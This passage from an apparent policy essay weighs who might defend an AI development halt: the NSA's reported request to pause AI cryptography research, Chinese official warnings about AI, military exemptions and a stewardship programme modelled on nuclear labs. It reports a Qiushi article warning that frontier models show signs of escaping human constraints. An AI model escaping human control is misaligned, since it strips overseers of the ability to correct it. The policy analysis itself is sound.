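The strongest sign that a security agency might defend a ban comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They had told the US government first and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer codes. According to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency had also asked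 the companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it.

If the report is right, the NSA wanted a moratorium for almost everyone and an exemption for a group it could supervise. It had a good defensive reason, because criminals could use the same methods. A spy agency may also value a weakness more if few others know about it, though nothing published shows that this was the NSA's motive. The companies restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued against slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

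Chinese officials have begun to talk about losing control of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

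These statements make China a possible defender of a halt, but a weak one so far. A warning in a party journal doesn't commit the government to anything, and a country that is behind benefits if the leading country stops. China would gain most from a halt that began after it had caught up, while the United States would want one that kept every country at its current position. A government that sincerely feared losing control of its own models would have a reason to stop whether it was ahead or behind.

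### Military exemptions and an AI stewardship programme

National-security exemptions are easy to write into a national law. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A halt with the same exclusion would let a defence ministry train models that companies could not, and the ministry could hire the researchers the halt had put out of work. Bostrom counts military exemptions among the ways a pause could backfire. Such exemptions would be harder to accept in a treaty between rivals, because each side would suspect the other of using its exempt laboratory to hide banned work, as the Soviet Union used Biopreparat to hide its biological weapons programme.

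A government could also preserve its ability to resume AI development without breaking a halt. Like the nuclear laboratories, an AI stewardship programme could study existing models, run small permitted experiments and keep a team ready to restart large training runs. If each person cost $1 million a year in salary and computing, a figure invented for illustration, the nuclear programme's $3.3 billion research budget would pay for 3,300 people. It would not pay for frontier training, since Anthropic alone spent more than twice that much on compute in the first half of 2026.

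Such a programme would make a halt easier for security agencies to accept and also quicker to end. If the halt gave the programme's directors money and a respected job, they might come to defend it, as the nuclear laboratories defended the test moratorium. But they would find it harder to promise that the existing technology was good enough. A warhead from the 1980s still deters an enemy if it works, whatever new warheads the enemy has built. The military value of an AI model depends much more on what other countries have, so a model kept from the start of the halt would reassure a defence ministry only while the ministry believed that no rival had trained a much better one.
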